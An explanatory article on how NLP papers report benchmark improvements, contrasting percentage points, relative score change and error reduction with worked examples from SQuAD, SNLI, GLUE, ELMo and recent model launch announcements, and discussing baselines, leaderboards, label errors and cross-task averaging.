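# How NLP papers report benchmark gains: absolute and relative improvement, small margins and outdated baselines

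## What a results table in an NLP paper contains

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with programs that handle human language, such as those that translate, answer questions, sort documents or write text. To support a new method, researchers usually run it on a public test, called a benchmark, and compare its score with those of earlier systems in a table. When they claim in an abstract to have improved on the "state of the art", meaning the best score so far, the evidence is normally one row of that table.

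A benchmark consists of items with known correct answers and a metric, the rule that turns a system's answers into a score. Researchers fit the system to a training set of items, use a development (or validation) set to make choices such as how long to train or which variant to keep, and measure the final system on a test set. If they instead chose the best of fifty variants by test score, they would partly be picking the variant that happens to suit the test items, and the published score would be too high.

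A researcher who has the test answers can do this without anyone noticing, so some benchmark makers withhold them. Stanford, which runs the question-answering benchmark SQuAD, never released its test set, so researchers send in their system and Stanford runs it. For GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, researchers download the test items without answers and upload their system's predictions to a website, which returns the score. Each user can submit twice a day.

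Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built a new SQuAD test set from the same source, Wikipedia, and found no evidence that years of repeated testing on the original set had inflated scores. Changing the kind of text had a much larger effect. Across a broad range of models, the average score fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews.

### Three benchmarks: SQuAD, SNLI and GLUE

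**SQuAD**, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, tests reading comprehension. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlight each answer in the text, so every correct answer is a span, a run of consecutive words from the paragraph. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as water vapor that condenses and "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". Version 1.1 has 87,599 questions for training, 10,570 for development and 9,533 for testing.

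SQuAD papers report exact match and F1. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the system's answer is identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system returns "monsoon trough". Without "the", the reference has four words. Both of the system's words are among them, so precision is 2/2, and they cover two of the four, so recall is 2/4. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here, while exact match is 0. For each question, the scoring program takes the highest score across the reference answers, then averages over all questions.

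In SQuAD 1.1 every question has an answer in the paragraph, so a system can do well by picking the likeliest-looking span. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that only look answerable. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" has no answer in the paragraph, but a system that picks the likeliest-looking span returns "Bald Eagle Protection Act". On these questions abstaining gets full marks and any other response gets zero. They make up 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions, so a program that always abstains gets an F1 of 48.9. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable. One model design scored 85.8 on version 1.1 and 66.3 on 2.0.

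**SNLI**, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, tests whether a system can identify how two sentences relate. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), crowdworkers read a photo's caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The system is given the caption and one of these sentences and must label the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". The corpus has 550,152 training pairs and 10,000 each for development and testing, and the test pairs are included in the public download.

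SNLI's metric is accuracy, the percentage of pairs the system labels correctly. The three labels are about equally common, so random guessing gets about 33%. Five people labelled each test pair. About 2% of the pairs have no official label because no three people agreed, and these pairs don't count towards accuracy. That leaves roughly 9,800 test pairs, so a tenth of a point is about ten pairs.

The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) combines nine existing datasets. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) wanted to reward systems that do well across tasks, so they ranked them by a single average score.

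| Task | What the system decides | Test items | Metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical English | 1,000 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | whether a film-review sentence is positive or negative | 1,800 | accuracy |
| MRPC | whether two news sentences mean the same | 1,700 | accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 1,400 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
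| QQP | whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing | 391,000 | accuracy and F1 |
| MNLI | entailment, neutral or contradiction, across genres | 20,000 | accuracy on familiar and on unfamiliar genres |
| QNLI | whether a Wikipedia sentence answers a question | 5,400 | accuracy |
| RTE | whether one text entails another | 3,000 | accuracy |
| WNLI | whether a sentence still follows once a noun replaces its pronoun | 146 | accuracy |

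QNLI is SQuAD in another form. The precipitation question, paired with the sentence about gravity, would make an item whose correct label is yes.

F1 on MRPC and QQP means something different from F1 on SQuAD. It combines precision, the share of pairs the system calls equivalent that really are, and recall, the share of equivalent pairs that it finds. F1 is used because 63% of the QQP pairs are not equivalent, so a system that always answers "no" would reach 63% accuracy without finding any equivalent pairs. CoLA uses Matthews correlation to avoid the same problem. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing, and GLUE tables multiply it by 100.

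Where a task has two metrics, the website averages them, and then it averages the nine task scores with equal weight. A GLUE point therefore combines accuracy, F1 and correlation, and can't simply be read as a percentage of correct answers. Because the tasks have equal weight, one more correct answer on WNLI, which has 146 items, raises the overall average by almost 0.08 points, while one more correct Quora pair barely changes it.

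Because GLUE's test labels are private, many papers report development scores instead, which are not directly comparable with test scores. *EmbBERT* (2025), which is about very small language models, uses the development set in place of the test set throughout, and the GLUE score of 89.0 in *NeoBERT* (2025) is also a development score. The best of the original baselines in *GLUE* averaged 70.0 on the test sets and 67.3 on the development sets, and WNLI alone accounts for the difference. On the WNLI test set, the researchers replaced the model's predictions with the most common label, which scored 65.1. On the development set, they kept the model's own predictions, which scored 22.5.

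### The rows

A typical table has the authors' baseline, the previous best result and the new system. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, introduced ELMo, a way of representing each word by a vector that depends on the sentence around it, and added it to existing models for six tasks. Two of their results look like this:

| Benchmark | Previous best | Authors' baseline | Baseline + ELMo | Increase (absolute / relative) |
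| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 84.4 | 81.1 | 85.8 | 4.7 / 24.9% |
| SNLI (accuracy) | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 ± 0.17 | 0.7 / 5.8% |

The baseline on SQuAD is an existing question-answering model. The new system is the same model with ELMo added, so the 4.7-point difference between them estimates what ELMo contributes. The previous best result comes from a different group's model, and the 1.4-point difference from it shows how the new system compares with the best earlier work. The last column has two figures because a gain can be computed in several ways. The "±" reflects how much scores vary between training runs.

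All the scores in that table belong to single models. Many papers also report an ensemble, a set of separately trained models whose predictions the researchers combine, for instance by averaging the probabilities they give to each answer. This helps because the models make partly different mistakes, some of which cancel out. An ensemble of eleven ELMo models raised the SQuAD score from 85.8 to 87.4, a gain of 1.6 points, which is more than the 1.4 by which the single model had beaten the previous best. On SNLI, an ensemble of five raised accuracy from 88.7 to 89.3 and increased the parameter count from 8 million to 40 million. A fair table compares like with like, because when a new ensemble is compared with an old single model, part of the gain comes from the extra models rather than the new method.

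Some tables have a row for human performance, which is usually not an upper limit on scores. For the original SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one crowdworker's answer to each question as the human prediction and scored it against the other workers' answers. Most mismatches were about where the answer begins and ends, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". The human score for version 1.1 is 91.2 F1. For version 2.0, the researchers took a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question and got 89.5 F1. They said the older method probably underestimates human performance.

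GLUE's human score, 87.1, comes from *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019). The annotators were crowdworkers who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples, and five of them voted on each of up to 500 test items per task. A system that passes 87.1 has therefore outscored a vote of briefly trained non-experts. Nangia and Bowman call the score a conservative estimate, and their evidence supports that. On CoLA the crowdworkers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 71.3. On the items where all five annotators agreed, the human average rose to 93.7.

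### Leaderboards

The previous best result often comes from a leaderboard, a public website that ranks systems by their score on one benchmark. Leaderboard entries give little detail. According to *What's in a Benchmark? (2026)*, an entry on the SWE-bench leaderboards consists of a name, a date, a score and a link. SWE-bench is a current benchmark in which systems repair real software bugs.

Leaderboards differ in who computes the scores. Stanford and the GLUE website do their own scoring, so every entry is scored on the same test data with the same code. The Stanford NLP Group describes the SNLI table on its page *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* as an informal catalogue of published results. Researchers who match or beat the top number write to one of the corpus's authors to get a row, and the row is only as reliable as the paper it comes from.

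A rank doesn't show why an entry did well either. Many SQuAD entries are anonymous or have no paper attached. On SWE-bench, an entry combines a language model with a scaffold, the program that lets the model run commands and edit files. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) had to identify each entry's model and scaffold by hand. It counted 30 models and 34 scaffolds but only 55 of the 1,020 possible pairings, so it is hard to tell whether an entry ranks where it does because of the model or the scaffold.

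### Where the three benchmarks stand in 2026

None of the three is still an active competition. In May 2024, the top scores on Stanford's SQuAD leaderboard dated from 2021. They were 95.7 F1 on version 1.1, where humans scored 91.2, and 93.2 on version 2.0, where humans scored 89.5. The newest entry, from September 2023, scored 87.0 on version 2.0. The site's code had last changed in October 2023 when Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked it in March 2025.

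Those scores leave little room for improvement. The SQuAD 2.0 paper reports that 7 of 100 supposedly unanswerable questions had answers when inspected. If that rate holds for the test set, the answer key is wrong on roughly 3% of all questions. First and second place on version 2.0 are 0.03 points apart, or about three questions.

As of July 2026, the last addition to SNLI's table was in 2021, at 93.1% accuracy. The table has no row for human performance. The closest available figure is the 89.0% rate at which an individual annotator's label matched the official one, which is generous because each annotator's own vote helped decide the official label.

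GLUE scores saturated fastest. The best average rose from 70.0 at the benchmark's launch in 2018 to 83.9 in May 2019. By January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa had reached 90.8, well above the human score of 87.1. Wang and others had already released SuperGLUE, a harder set of tasks with a human score of 89.8, which DeBERTa also passed, scoring 89.9 as a single model and 90.3 as an ensemble. Microsoft announced another first place on GLUE in October 2022. The tracking site CodeSOTA, in *GLUE & SuperGLUE*, describes both benchmarks as effectively retired since late 2022. Researchers who build small encoders, models that turn text into vectors rather than write it, still report GLUE scores to compare their models with older ones, as in *NeoBERT*.

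Developers of large language models moved on to other tests. CodeSOTA lists MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, along with GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard, HELM and LiveBench. By January 2025, MMLU too had become easy enough that researchers released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 much harder questions. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 bugs, the best entry on the leaderboard in July 2026 had fixed 396, and the top entries were already too close to rank.

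## Percentage points, relative change and error reduction

The last column of the ELMo table lists "4.7 / 24.9%" for SQuAD. Both figures describe the same gain, from 81.1 F1 for the baseline to 85.8 with ELMo. A third figure, 5.8%, could also describe it. In the formulas below, *old* is the baseline's score and *new* is the new system's score, both out of 100.

| Measure | Formula | ELMo on SQuAD |
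| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute improvement | new − old | 85.8 − 81.1 = 4.7 points |
| Relative score change | (new − old) / old | 4.7 / 81.1 = 5.8% |
| Relative error reduction | (new − old) / (100 − old) | 4.7 / 18.9 = 24.9% |

The absolute gain is the difference between two percentages, measured in percentage points. Relative change divides that gain by the old system's score, and error reduction divides it by the old system's shortfall from a perfect score. The baseline fell 18.9 points short and the new model falls 14.2 points short, so the error reduction is about a quarter.

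Relative score change and error reduction have the same numerator, so their ratio depends only on the old score. Error reduction equals relative score change multiplied by old / (100 − old). The two are equal at an old score of 50. At 81.1, error reduction is 4.3 times the relative score change, and at 95 it is 19 times. Below 50, the relative score change is larger, and at an old score of 10 it is nine times the error reduction.

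### ELMo's "increase" column

Peters and colleagues report the gain in points and the error reduction for all six of their tasks. The table below adds the relative score change, calculated from their scores. Besides SQuAD and SNLI, the tasks are semantic role labelling (working out who did what to whom), coreference (finding phrases that refer to the same thing), named entity recognition (finding names of people, places and organisations) and SST-5 (sorting film-review sentences into five grades from very negative to very positive).

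| Task | Metric | Baseline | With ELMo | Points | Relative score change | Error reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD | F1 | 81.1 | 85.8 | 4.7 | 5.8% | 24.9% |
| SNLI | accuracy | 88.0 | 88.7 | 0.7 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Role labelling | F1 | 81.4 | 84.6 | 3.2 | 3.9% | 17.2% |
| Coreference | average F1 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 3.2 | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Named entities | F1 | 90.15 | 92.22 | 2.06 | 2.3% | 21% |
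| SST-5 | accuracy | 51.4 | 54.7 | 3.3 | 6.4% | 6.8% |

In this table, 5.8% is the relative score change for SQuAD and the error reduction for SNLI.

The caption of the original table calls the second figure in the column a "relative" improvement over the paper's baseline. The phrase "relative error reduction" appears only in the text, so anyone reading the table alone has to do the division to find out which formula was used. The project page of AllenNLP, the Allen Institute's NLP software library, reprints the column without that text. A reader who took the 5.8% in "0.7 / 5.8%" as a relative score change would expect SNLI accuracy to have risen from 88.0 to 93.1.

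The text and the table also give different figures. Peters and colleagues write in the introduction that ELMo brings relative error reductions of "up to 20%", and in the results section that they range from 6% to 20%. The table lists 24.9% for SQuAD and 21% for named entity recognition, so the text understates the result. The table is the better source to quote because readers can recompute its figures from the scores beside them.

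### How the choice of measure can reverse an ordering

Suppose one method raises accuracy on a benchmark from 50% to 60%, and another raises accuracy on a different benchmark from 90% to 95%.

| | 50 → 60 | 90 → 95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points | 10 | 5 |
| Relative score change | 20% | 5.6% |
| Error reduction | 20% | 50% |

The first gain is larger in points and in relative score change, but the second is larger in error reduction. Per 100 questions, the first method cuts wrong answers from 50 to 40, and the second cuts them from 10 to 5. A person who has to find and correct every wrong answer would therefore have a fifth fewer to correct with the first method and half as many with the second.

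ELMo's results show the same reversal. Named entity recognition gained fewer points than SST-5 (2.06 against 3.3) but had a larger error reduction (21% against 6.8%). Role labelling and coreference both gained 3.2 points, but the error reduction for role labelling is almost twice as large because its baseline was higher, at 81.4.

Which of two gains is larger can also depend on whether they are measured in points or as relative score change. A step from 20 to 25 is 5 points and 25%, while a step from 80 to 90 is 10 points and 12.5%.

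When several methods start from the same baseline on the same benchmark, percentage points, relative change and error reduction all rank them identically, because each measure divides every method's gain by the same number. The choice of measure matters for comparisons across tasks, or across papers with different baselines.

The choice of measure can change the size of the difference between two gains even when it doesn't change which gain is larger. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026), accuracy rises from 17% to 62% on the easy part of a benchmark, but only from 57% to 66% on real data. The paper calculates the share of the benchmark gain that fails to carry over to real data. This share is 78.5% when measured in percentage points but 60.0% in error reduction, because a 9-point gain removes a larger fraction of the errors when the starting error rate is 43% than when it is 83%.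 It is 80.3% in log-odds, the logarithm of the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, which gives a point more weight near 0% and 100% than in the middle. The benchmark gain was larger in every run on all three scales, and the paper reports the whole range of shares.

### What "%" and "relative" mean in different papers

Many papers write "%" when they mean percentage points. Peters and colleagues write that F1 "improved by 4.7% from 81.1% to 85.8%", and in the same sentence report a 24.9% error reduction and a 1.4% improvement over the previous best single model. The 4.7% and 1.4% are percentage points, while the 24.9% is a share of the error. A relative improvement of 4.7% on 81.1 would give 84.9. The two scores make the meaning clear here, but a reader who sees only "improves F1 by 4.7%" in a later paper can't tell whether it means points or relative change.

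Ni, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Skill*, describe a system that writes "skills", files of instructions that a language model reads before it does a task. They compared it with prompting the models directly, using five models and four benchmarks. The paper gives the average improvement as "10.8%" in the abstract, "10.8% points" in the introduction and 36.1% in the conclusion, all for the same experiments and baseline. The 19 gains in the main table average 10.8 points, so the introduction has the right unit. The 36.1% is an average of relative score changes.

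The word "relative" is also ambiguous. In ELMo's column it means error reduction, while *ANAGENT For Enhancing Scientific Table & Figure Analysis* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the change as a share of the old score. The paper presents a system in which four language-model agents work together to write analyses of the tables and figures in scientific papers, and reports improvements of "up to" 13.43% without extra training. That figure is for Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose overall score rose from 25.8 to about 29.3, a gain of 3.5 points, or 13.4% of the old score. Measured as error reduction, the same gain would be 4.7%.

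*Early Prediction for Merged vs Abandoned Code Changes in Modern Code Reviews* (Islam, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) reports both measures under other names. Its model predicts whether a software project will accept a proposed change. The paper reports that this model "relatively improves" on the previous best model by 14–23%, which is the relative score change, and that the "normalized" improvement is 44–54%, which is the error reduction. A reader coming from the ELMo paper would mistake the 14–23% for an error reduction and underrate the result by half or more.

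"Relative change" is confusing partly because benchmark results can be given as accuracy or as error rates. It naturally means a fraction of the old accuracy in a table of accuracies, but a fraction of the old error in a table of error rates, even though the systems and their answers are the same. If a paper prints the old and new scores next to any percentage, readers can compute the percentage-point difference, the relative change and the error reduction.

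### A relative cut in errors: GPT-5.2

Developers of large language models often announce improvements as cuts in errors. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that, on a set of ChatGPT queries, responses with errors were "30%rel less common" with GPT-5.2 Thinking than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. The suffix "rel" marks the figure as relative, and the appendix gives the underlying error rates for both models.

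| ChatGPT answers without errors | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Points | Relative score change | Error reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With web search | 91.2% | 93.9% | 2.7 | 3.0% | 31% |
| Without web search | 87.3% | 88.0% | 0.7 | 0.8% | 5.5% |

With search on, about one response in 11 contained an error before, and about one in 16 does now. A 30% reduction is a fair description of this improvement, but it applies only with search. Without search, the reduction is 5.5%. OpenAI states that search was on and that the model ran at maximum reasoning effort. It adds that other models detected the errors and may make errors themselves.

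Elsewhere in the same announcement, "%" means percentage points. OpenAI reports that the average score on an internal test of spreadsheet tasks for junior investment bankers is "9.3% higher", up from 59.1% to 68.4%. This is a gain of 9.3 points, a relative score increase of 15.7% and an error reduction of 22.7%. OpenAI also says GPT-5.2 cuts error rates roughly in half for chart reading and for understanding software interfaces. Based on the appendix scores with a Python tool, the reductions are 43% and 62%, respectively.

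A gain can also be reported as a ratio. OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as "three times less likely" than its predecessor to misstate its own capabilities. The rates in the page's table are 12.2% for the predecessor and 4.2% for the new model, a drop of 8 percentage points, or 66%. The Next Web (2026) printed both rates, which is more useful than the ratio, but called them the model's hallucination rate. That term covers much more than misstatements about a model's own capabilities.

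### Where each measure works and where it fails

Percentage points are the easiest measure to check because, on an accuracy benchmark, they convert directly into test items. ELMo's gain of 0.7 points on SNLI means about 69 more correct pairs out of roughly 9,800. Successive gains in points can also be added. If one change takes a model from 81.1 to 84.0 and a second takes it to 85.8, the gains of 2.9 and 1.8 points sum to 4.7. The two error reductions, 15.3% and 11.3%, sum to 26.6%, but the total error reduction is 24.9%, because the second is measured against a smaller starting error.

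A gain in percentage points doesn't reflect how much error was left to remove. Raising accuracy from 50% to 51% removes a fiftieth of the errors, while raising it from 98% to 99% removes half of them.

The value of a point also depends on the length of the scale. Newer benchmarks where a language model grades the responses use different scales, including 1 to 10, 0 to 100 and 0 to 5. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) calculates that a gain of 0.2 on MT-Bench, which runs from 1 to 10, is a gain of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 5. The paper collects 157 headline improvements on such benchmarks, of which 60 could be converted to a common scale and 53 were win rates. It had to leave out the remaining 44, among them totals whose range the original papers never stated.

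Error reduction doesn't depend on where a scale puts zero, as long as the maximum score stands for the same quality. A step from 8.0 to 8.2 on a scale from 1 to 10 covers a tenth of the distance to a perfect grade, and it still does when the grades are converted linearly to a scale from 0 to 5. The relative score change is 2.5% on the first scale and 2.9% on the second, because zero is in a different place.

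Relative score change suits quantities that have a true zero and no maximum, such as speed or cost. Benchmark scores have a maximum, and a system with no ability often doesn't score zero. Random guessing gets about 33% on SNLI and 50% on a task with two equally common labels. On the two-label task, a system that goes from 60% to 70% doubles its lead over guessing, but its relative score change is only 17%.

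When scores are low, a small gain in points can be a large relative change. GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 14.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, up from 12.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The gain is 2.1 points, a relative score change of 17%, but the new model still failed on 85% of the problems, and the error reduction is 2.4%. Guo and colleagues report a similar case in one row of a table. When their model Qwen3-VL-8B was given one worked example, its score for shared wording with a reference text rose from 10.2 to about 13.0, and its score for similar meaning rose from 44.7 to about 49.2. The gain for meaning is larger in points, 4.4 against 2.8, but the paper reports improvements of 9.88% for meaning and 27.76% for wording.

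Error reduction is most useful near the top of a scale, where even a large improvement amounts to only a few percentage points. On the telecom part of τ2-bench, a test in which models handle support requests from a simulated customer, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 95.6% and GPT-5.2 Thinking 98.7%. That 3.1-point gain cut the failure rate from 4.4% to 1.3%, a reduction of about 70%, which matters a lot to a company that has to deal with each failed request.

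Error reduction can be large even when the baseline has little error left. Any system that reaches 100% has an error reduction of 100%, whatever the baseline's score. On problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 99.4% and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 100.0%, a difference of 0.6 points and an error reduction of 100%. With so little error left, ordinary variation between runs can also look like a large error reduction.

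Error reduction has no clear meaning for F1, and four of the six figures in ELMo's column are error reductions of F1. On SQuAD, the distance from 100 is the average word overlap missing from the answers. A system with an F1 of 81.1 on 1,000 questions might answer 811 perfectly and miss 189 completely, or it might answer 622 perfectly and get half marks on the other 378. To reach 85.8, the first system has to fix 47 completely wrong answers, and the second has to correct the boundaries of 94 answers that were already half right, but both changes count as a 24.9% error reduction.

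The other kind of F1, which GLUE uses for pairs of sentences or questions, has a similar problem. It equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses), so the denominator changes with the system's answers. Suppose 500 of 1,000 pairs are equivalent, and a system finds 400 of them, misses 100 and wrongly accepts 100 others. It makes 200 mistakes and its F1 is 80. Removing 50 mistakes of either kind cuts the total by 25%, but the effect on F1 differs. If the system finds 50 of the pairs it used to miss, F1 rises to 85.7, an error reduction of 29%. If it instead drops 50 of its false alarms, F1 rises to 84.2, an error reduction of 21%.

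When a benchmark such as GLUE averages accuracies, F1 scores and correlations, the "error" is 100 minus that average, and it isn't a share of anything.

### Wrong test labels as a ceiling

Error reduction treats 100 as the score of a perfect system. If *w* percent of the test labels are wrong, a system that answers everything correctly scores only about 100 − *w*. A better system could then remove about 100 − *w* − old points of error, and the rest of the measured error comes from the wrong labels.

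The top leaderboard score on SQuAD 2.0 is 93.2, which leaves 6.8 points of error. A spot check by the dataset's creators suggests that the answer key is wrong on about 3% of all questions, so wrong keys could account for 3 of those points. One more point would reduce the error by 15% under the usual formula, but by 26% if those 3 points are excluded and only 3.8 remain.

The correction works only if systems never match the wrong labels, and they sometimes do. The training and test questions come from the same crowdworkers, so a system can learn to abstain on the kind of question that the crowdworkers wrongly thought unanswerable, and be scored as correct. If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, a system can score above 97 only by matching some of them. Near the ceiling, the usual formula may therefore understate a real improvement, or it may count better imitation of the annotators as progress.

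Newer benchmarks have wrong labels too. MRCR, which tests whether a model can find a particular passage in a very long conversation, had wrong reference answers in about 5% of its tasks until OpenAI corrected them in a second version. A perfect model would have scored not much above 95% on the original version. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 98.2% in one setting of the corrected version. OpenAI also left the airline part of τ2-bench out of its results because the reference answers were of lower quality.

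To find bad items without rereading whole benchmarks, *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares how often six sizes of Qwen3 answer each item correctly and selects suspicious items for review. Its examples include items with wrong reference answers and items with other faults, such as an ambiguous name.

Problems with SNLI's labels come more often from disagreement among people than from plain mistakes. Individual annotators matched the official label 89.0% of the time, so some of the 11.3% of pairs that ELMo got wrong probably have no single right answer.

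### Averaging gains across tasks

Averaging point gains across several tasks gives a single summary number, but it treats a point on every task as equal. Šuppa, Ridzik and colleagues (2025) argue against this in *skLEP*, a benchmark of nine Slovak language tasks modelled on GLUE. They expect F1 scores above 95 for part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on) and around 75 for question answering. They therefore equate one point with a 20% error reduction on the first task and about 3% on the second. With a score of 75, the second figure should be 4%. The contrast is larger on their actual baseline, SlovakBERT, which scores 98.04 on tagging and 74.36 on question answering. A one-point gain over that baseline removes 51% of the error on tagging and 3.9% on question answering.

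Šuppa and colleagues therefore report two summaries for every model, the average score and the average error reduction compared with SlovakBERT. DeBERTaV3-Large, an English model, has the same average score as SlovakBERT, 83.95, but an average error reduction of −10.22%. They take this as a sign that SlovakBERT may be the better choice for someone who wants balanced performance.

The individual task results make that less convincing. DeBERTaV3-Large is 9.1 points better than SlovakBERT at deciding whether one text follows from another, an error reduction of 26%. It is 0.92 points worse at telling positive from negative customer reviews, where SlovakBERT already scores 97.63, and this gives an error reduction of −39%. The gain is about 151 test items and the loss about 10, yet the loss has more effect on the average. Error reduction also has no lower limit. ModernBERT-Base falls 6.5 points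 short of SlovakBERT on tagging, an error reduction of −333%. A plain average gives too little weight to nearly solved tasks, but an average of error reductions can give them so much weight that they determine the result.

Error reduction can give extreme negative values when a high score drops, and one way to avoid this is to measure losses differently from gains. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022), a thesis on highlighting the parts of an image that led a classifier to its decision, combines one test with scores between 0.6 and 0.8 and another with scores between 0.05 and 0.15. An average of plain differences would mostly reflect the first test. For scores close to the maximum, the thesis divides a gain by the distance from the old score to the maximum, as error reduction does, but divides a loss by the old score itself, which keeps the result between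 −100% and 100%. Gains and losses of the same size then no longer balance. With a baseline of 98.04, a half-point gain would count as about 26% and a half-point loss as about −0.5%, so a system that gained half a point on one such task and lost half a point on another would show a large average improvement.

Averages of relative score changes have the opposite bias, towards tasks with low baseline scores. The 36.1% in *Prompt2Skill* is such an average. Ni and colleagues warn in an appendix that it is neither a gain in percentage points nor a relative change in pooled accuracy, and that a result with a small baseline score can contribute a large relative change. In their table, Qwen3-8B went from 4.4% to 7.9% on a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, a gain of 3.5 points that counts as 80% in the average. GPT-5.5 went from 52.5% to 86.1% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, a gain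 of 33.6 points that counts as 64%.

The smallest of the five models, Llama-3.2-1B, accounts for about 40% of the total relative change. Its scores more than doubled on two benchmarks, where it started at 14.0% and 20.7%. Without this model, the average relative change drops from 36% to about 25%, while the average gain drops only from 10.8 to 9.8 points. If the scores are averaged before the relative change is calculated, they rise from 40.9% to 51.7%, a relative change of 26%.

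Ni and colleagues also report an 83.0% average improvement over skills published by others. More than half of this comes from one of the 19 results. Llama-3.2-1B scored 4.8% on SQuAD with the published skill and 49.2% with the new one, a relative change of 925%. Without that result, the average is about 36%.

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) argue against averaging scores at all in *What are the best systems?*. They object to benchmarks such as GLUE that average metrics on different scales. They don't think rescaling is enough, because a common scale still doesn't reflect how hard each task is, and some metrics have no upper limit to rescale by. Their example compares three systems on six tests where lower scores are better. Scores range from 10 to 15 on one test and stay below 1 on three others. System A has the best mean because it does best on the test with the large scores, although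 it is the worst of the three on half of the tests.

Their alternative is to rank the systems on each task, add up each system's ranks and order the systems by the total, a voting method known as the Borda count. In the example this puts A last and C first. Multiplying all the scores on one task by ten would not affect the result, since the order on that task stays the same. The method is suited to finding the best system overall, but it ignores the size of every gain. If two systems are compared on six tasks, one that wins five by a tenth of a point and loses the sixth by thirty points ranks first.

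## Which earlier result the gain is measured from

Percentage points, relative score change and error reduction are all calculated from an earlier score, and researchers usually have at least two to choose from: their own baseline and the previous best result. The gain over the baseline estimates what the new component adds, as with ELMo on SQuAD. A gain over the previous best system may come partly from differences in design, training data and tuning.

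A simple sum connects the two gains:

gain over baseline = (previous best − baseline) + (new score − previous best)

A system built on a weak baseline must close the gap between that baseline and the best earlier result before it can set a record. A useful component can therefore bring a large gain over the baseline but barely improve on the best earlier result.

### ELMo's two margins

Splitting ELMo's gains this way gives very different results for the six tasks. The previous best scores are the single-model ones that Peters and colleagues list.

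| Task | Baseline | Previous best | With ELMo | Gain over baseline | Baseline's gap to previous best | Gain over previous best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD | 81.1 | 84.4 | 85.8 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SNLI | 88.0 | 88.6 | 88.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Role labelling | 81.4 | 81.7 | 84.6 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| Coreference | 67.2 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Named entities | 90.15 | 91.93 | 92.22 | 2.06 | 1.78 | 0.29 |
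| SST-5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 54.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

Peters and colleagues write that adding ELMo alone "significantly improves the state of the art in every case". This combines two comparisons. The gain from adding ELMo alone is measured against the baseline, while the change in the state of the art, shown in the last column, is measured against the previous best result. The two gains are equal for coreference, where the baseline was the previous best single model, and nearly equal for role labelling.

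On SNLI, 0.6 of the 0.7-point gain only brought the baseline level with the earlier record, so ELMo beat that record by 0.1 points, or about ten test pairs. ELMo's score is the highest in every row, so "improves" is correct. "Significantly" is hard to defend for SNLI, where the margin over the earlier record is smaller than the ±0.17 printed beside the score.

The margin on named entities is small because the previous best system, which Peters and others had published in 2017, already used word vectors from a language model, though only from its top layer. ELMo learns a weighted mix of all the layers. The 0.29 points are therefore roughly what the mix adds to a system that uses only the top layer, and the 2.06 points are what such vectors add to a model that has none. The previous best system on SST-5 also used context-dependent word vectors. It was the same network with CoVe, an earlier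 set taken from a translation system, in place of ELMo. ELMo adds 3.3 points to the network with neither, which is 1.0 point more than CoVe adds.

Peters and colleagues also ran the in-between comparison themselves, on development sets:

| Task | Without ELMo | Top layer only | All layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD | 80.8 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| SNLI | 88.1 | 89.1 | 89.5 |
| Role labelling | 81.6 | 84.1 | 84.8 |

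The "deep" in the paper's title refers to using all the layers, which adds 0.4 to 0.7 points over using only the top layer. The top layer alone gives most of the gain over the baseline.

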